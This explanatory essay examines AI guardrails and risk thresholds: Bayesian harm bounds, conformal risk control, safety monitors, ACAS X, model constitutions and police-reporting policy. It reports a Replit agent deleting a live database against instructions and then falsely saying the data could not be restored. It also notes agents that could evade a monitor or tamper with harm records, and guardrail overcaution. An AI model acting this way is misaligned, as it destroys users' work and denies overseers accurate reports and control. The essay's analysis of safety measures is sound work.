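One proposal for an AI guardrail compares the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the correct member may be outvoted. If it listens to whoever predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger. But some members are more credible than others, so the guardrail also needs to account for how well each theory fits the evidence.

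Their bound for independent data uses the theory τ with the highest value of

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ).

For leaving the gates shut, this product is 0.00009 for the sound wall, 0.0018 for the weak wall and 0.000001 for the third theory. The weak-wall theory has the largest product, so the guardrail uses its forecast of 0.02, which is about ten times the average forecast. The guardrail would not use a theory that predicted certain failure but had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, because its product would be only 0.0001.

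The proof relies on the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. The chosen theory is then no more probable than the true theory, but its probability multiplied by its forecast of harm is at least as large. Its forecast of harm therefore can't be smaller than the true theory's. The proposition does not establish how much data is enough.

An agent's data are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any kept theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every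 step.

With a limit C of 0.01, the guardrail would treat the dam like this:

| α | Theories kept | Leaving the gates shut | Opening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sound wall | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.05 | Sound wall, weak wall | Blocked | Allowed |
| 0.005 | All three | Blocked | Blocked |

If the true theory had an initial probability of 1%, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.0005, so the guardrail would block both choices. Blocking is useful when doing nothing is safe, but at the dam, doing nothing means leaving the gates shut, which is one of the two choices blocked as too dangerous.

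### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game. The agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and each choice earns a partly random reward. At the start, 1,024 theories about which features make an action valuable are equally probable. If a single reward exceeds a set level, an explosion ends the game. The most rewarding actions are therefore often the most dangerous, as they might be for a company that puts profit ahead of safety.

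Over 10,000 games for each setting, the guardrail with a small α blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. A guardrail given the true theory had almost no explosions when the risk limit C was small. But explosions were also common with this guardrail when C was 0.1, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

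The 95% guarantee in this game would require α to be below 0.00005, so the settings that allowed useful rewards had no meaningful guarantee. A separate test compared the guardrail's bounds with the true chances of harm. With a large α, the bounds were high enough for most actions but usually too low for those with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The guardrail therefore had the same fault as a forecast that is calibrated on average but wrong in emergencies.

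Bengio and colleagues list several other unsolved problems. Nobody knows how to limit the guardrail's overcaution. The probabilities are too hard to compute exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so the guardrail can't learn from the data alone which one is right.

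*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the idea further by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. The paper is a research plan, so it does not show whether the bounds would be useful in a real emergency.

### When the truth is not on the list

Both guarantees assume that the true theory is among those considered. Suppose the real danger tonight is a crack in the foundations that gives the dam a 30% chance of failing, and none of the three theories includes it. The pessimistic agent will calculate a worst expected loss of at most 20 from leaving the gates shut, whatever the value of β, when the true expected loss is 300. A guardrail with a limit of 0.03 will allow the gates to stay shut, whatever the value of α.

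If the true theory is missing from the list, the calculation won't reveal it, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed theories. More data may not help. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, belief then settles on the theories closest to the truth. But that closeness is measured across all the data, and nearly all the data come from quiet nights, when a cracked dam looks like a sound one.

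Cohen and Hutter propose considering every theory that a computer could in principle simulate. This set is unlikely to leave out the truth, but the calculation is impossible to carry out. A practical controller could instead assign some probability to all its theories being wrong, as Ord and colleagues do to an argument being flawed. Someone would still have to guess how likely a disaster is in that case.

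### Conformal risk control

Another method needs no theories at all, only past cases. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), a system has a dial λ that makes it more cautious as it turns up. For the dam, λ could determine how low a harm forecast has to be before the controller leaves the gates shut. There are n past cases, Lᵢ(λ) is the loss the system would have had in case i at that setting, and no loss can exceed B. The method picks the lowest setting at which

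(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in the next case is then at most α, a target chosen in advance. The extra B allows for the worst possible loss in that case. The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average loss. The proof also requires that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious.

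Suppose the loss is 1 if the controller misses a dam failure and 0 otherwise. After 40 quiet nights, the left-hand side is 1/41, or 0.024, at every setting. If the target is 3%, the method picks the least cautious setting, which never opens the gates. If the target is 0.1%, no setting qualifies, and the controller must use the most cautious one, which always opens them. The method can't pick a setting in between because the record contains no failures.

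A target of 0.1% would take 999 quiet nights, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The method needs fewer nights because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over the past cases as well as the next one. A particular dam with an unlucky set of past cases may therefore have a risk higher than α.

The average also covers routine and dangerous cases together. If 1 night in 1,000 is an emergency, a controller can miss the harm in every emergency and still meet a target average loss of 0.001. If the climate changes and 1 night in 20 is an emergency, the average loss rises to 0.05, which is 50 times the target. The guarantee no longer applies because the new nights are not exchangeable with the old ones.

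*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) handles differences between past and new cases by giving more weight to the past cases most relevant to the new one. Its bound on risk becomes looser as those differences grow, and a rare emergency may have no relevant past cases to weight.

Opening the gates more readily prevents more failures but also ruins more farmland through false alarms, so the total loss can rise as the controller becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses, but the expected loss can then exceed the target by an amount proportional to √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings on the dial and n is the number of nights. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 0.24 for ten settings and 40 nights, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 2.3 million nights.

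*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its guarantee on stability, meaning that adding one case should hardly affect the result. This condition is hard to meet for rare disasters, because a single dam failure in the record could completely change the best setting.

### Simple monitors and fallbacks

Engineers often avoid estimating the probability of harm during the emergency. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a design in which a complex controller runs the system while a simple monitor watches it. The monitor hands control to a simple backup controller before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not rescue it. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

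Suppose the water behind the dam never rises faster than half a metre an hour, and the gates take two hours to stop it rising. A monitor that opens the gates when the water is 1 metre from the top will always act in time, whatever the learned controller forecasts. This guarantee depends on a working gauge and on the half-metre limit, which a record storm could exceed. The monitor also doesn't protect against other dangers, such as a cracked foundation.

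The monitor still leaves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Every storm that brings the water to within 1 metre of the top now ruins the farmers' land, even if the rain is about to stop. A wider margin would protect against faster floods but ruin the land more often. The engineers' choice of margin is a judgment about probabilities and losses, made in advance when they have time to discuss it.

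An automated car's fallback is usually to come to a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition, though the earlier cases of blocked streets and rear-end crashes show that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft doesn't have this option because it can't stop in the air.

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft, uses probabilities. Its designers divide encounters between aircraft into many states, described by quantities such as the difference in height, the climb rates and the time until the aircraft pass. They estimate how likely each state is to lead to each of the others, and assign a large penalty to a near collision and smaller ones to alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then works backwards from when the aircraft pass to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each state. The aircraft carries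 the results as a table.

Because the calculation runs backwards, it includes the benefit of waiting a second for better information. The designers can reduce false alerts by raising the penalty for them, then use simulated encounters to measure how many more near collisions result.

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues compared the table in one version of ACAS X with conditions they had proved to be safe, and found states in which the table's advice violated those conditions. So even a carefully optimised table benefits from a separate check. Unlike in the dam case, the designers of ACAS X could base their model on records of a great many ordinary flights, and they knew the emergency would always be two aircraft getting too close.

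### Written rules for general AI models

A general AI model may face emergencies that its developers never listed, so developers also give it principles in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to take special care just before potentially destructive actions, which it considers the time when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also asks Claude to look for ways to keep its choices reversible during long tasks, so that it can keep working while it waits for an answer.

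Anthropic also absolutely prohibits Claude from doing a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. Anthropic adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects.

Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when doing so would turn out well. The company accepts losing some good outcomes to make terrible ones less likely, because nobody can yet verify an AI's values and judgment well enough to know when to trust it.

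At the dam, preferring less variable outcomes can conflict with avoiding irreversible actions. If the true chance of failure is 0.0005, leaving the gates shut has an expected loss of 0.5 but a small chance of losing 1,000. Opening them always loses 1. A controller that accepted a worse average for less variation would open the gates, while one that avoided irreversible actions would leave them shut. In most office and programming tasks, both kinds of caution favor doing nothing, because it is reversible and predictable.

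Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal, the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Failing does little harm when a model lacks permission to delete a file. But a flood controller that fails its task leaves the gates as they are, which could be harmful, so engineers would need to supplement the code with a fallback for that case.

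### Do AI agents avoid destructive actions?

OpenAI has tested whether its coding models preserve a user's work instead of deleting or overwriting it. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex and 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from 2025. OpenAI had noticed that its models were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes a user had made, so during training it simulated a user making conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

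The improvement is real, but the score doesn't measure the chance of losing data in ordinary use, because the tests deliberately create situations in which a model might destroy something. A model that never deleted anything could also score well, even though it would be useless to someone who wanted a folder cleaned up. Newer models have replaced all three.

An agent can also misjudge whether its own action is reversible, and a rule about irreversible actions depends on the agent getting this right. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

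### When should a company call the police?

Asking a person to review a decision usually has little downside. Reporting someone to the police can harm that person even if the report is mistaken, so it needs a separate action threshold.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI closed it, but did not tell the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Korean lawyer's column (정, 2026), the victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an education assistant, and another 27 people were injured.

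After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that the company had already made its criteria more flexible and would report the original account if it were discovered today. Global News asked when the criteria had changed, but OpenAI did not answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the current rule, under which reviewers notify the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, method or time.

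The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police and that managers overruled it. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, claiming that a single call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody has proved this claim, and the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

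Judging the threshold by this attack alone would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, since a company that reported everyone would have reported the attacker. What matters is how many other people a lower threshold would affect. Suppose that a company flags 100,000 accounts for violent content, and that ten of their users will go on to attack someone:

| Threshold | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that concern an attacker |
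|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 of 10 | 100 | 2.9% |
| Low | 8 of 10 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

The lower threshold identifies five more attackers and mistakenly reports 1,900 more people to the police. If an attack counts as a loss of 1,000 and a mistaken report as a loss of 1, the lower threshold is better as long as the police can stop more than 38% of the additional attackers. If a mistaken report counts as a loss of 3, the additional reports add a loss of 5,700, and the lower threshold is worse even if the police stop all five attackers, which would prevent a loss of 5,000.

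The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest if reports lead to a careful inquiry, because deaths are permanent and in most cases an officer can visit, find nothing and leave. The police may know whether someone has a gun or a history of violence, which a chat company can't see. A report would then provide information before anyone takes a drastic step, as the dam's gauge does.

But some reports do lasting damage. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on chats in which he had allegedly planned to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child if he is guilty, but the harm of his detention cannot be undone if he is innocent.

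In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. He fears this would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same duty could spread to email and stored documents. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish their reporting criteria and the number of reports they make. Futurism warns that someone could impersonate an enemy and type violent threats to have police raid the enemy's home, which a lower threshold would make easier.

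A second opinion could reduce both kinds of error. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, describes discussions about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. This would help if the experts could respond quickly and had good reasons when they disagreed with OpenAI's reviewers. The minister also said that OpenAI would apply its new criteria to accounts it had flagged earlier, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not confirm this.

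OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the authorities between July and September 2026 and believes they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company has not published how many reports led to arrests, how many accounts it considered, or how the number of reports compares with earlier quarters. Even a count of arrests would not show how many attacks the reports had prevented.
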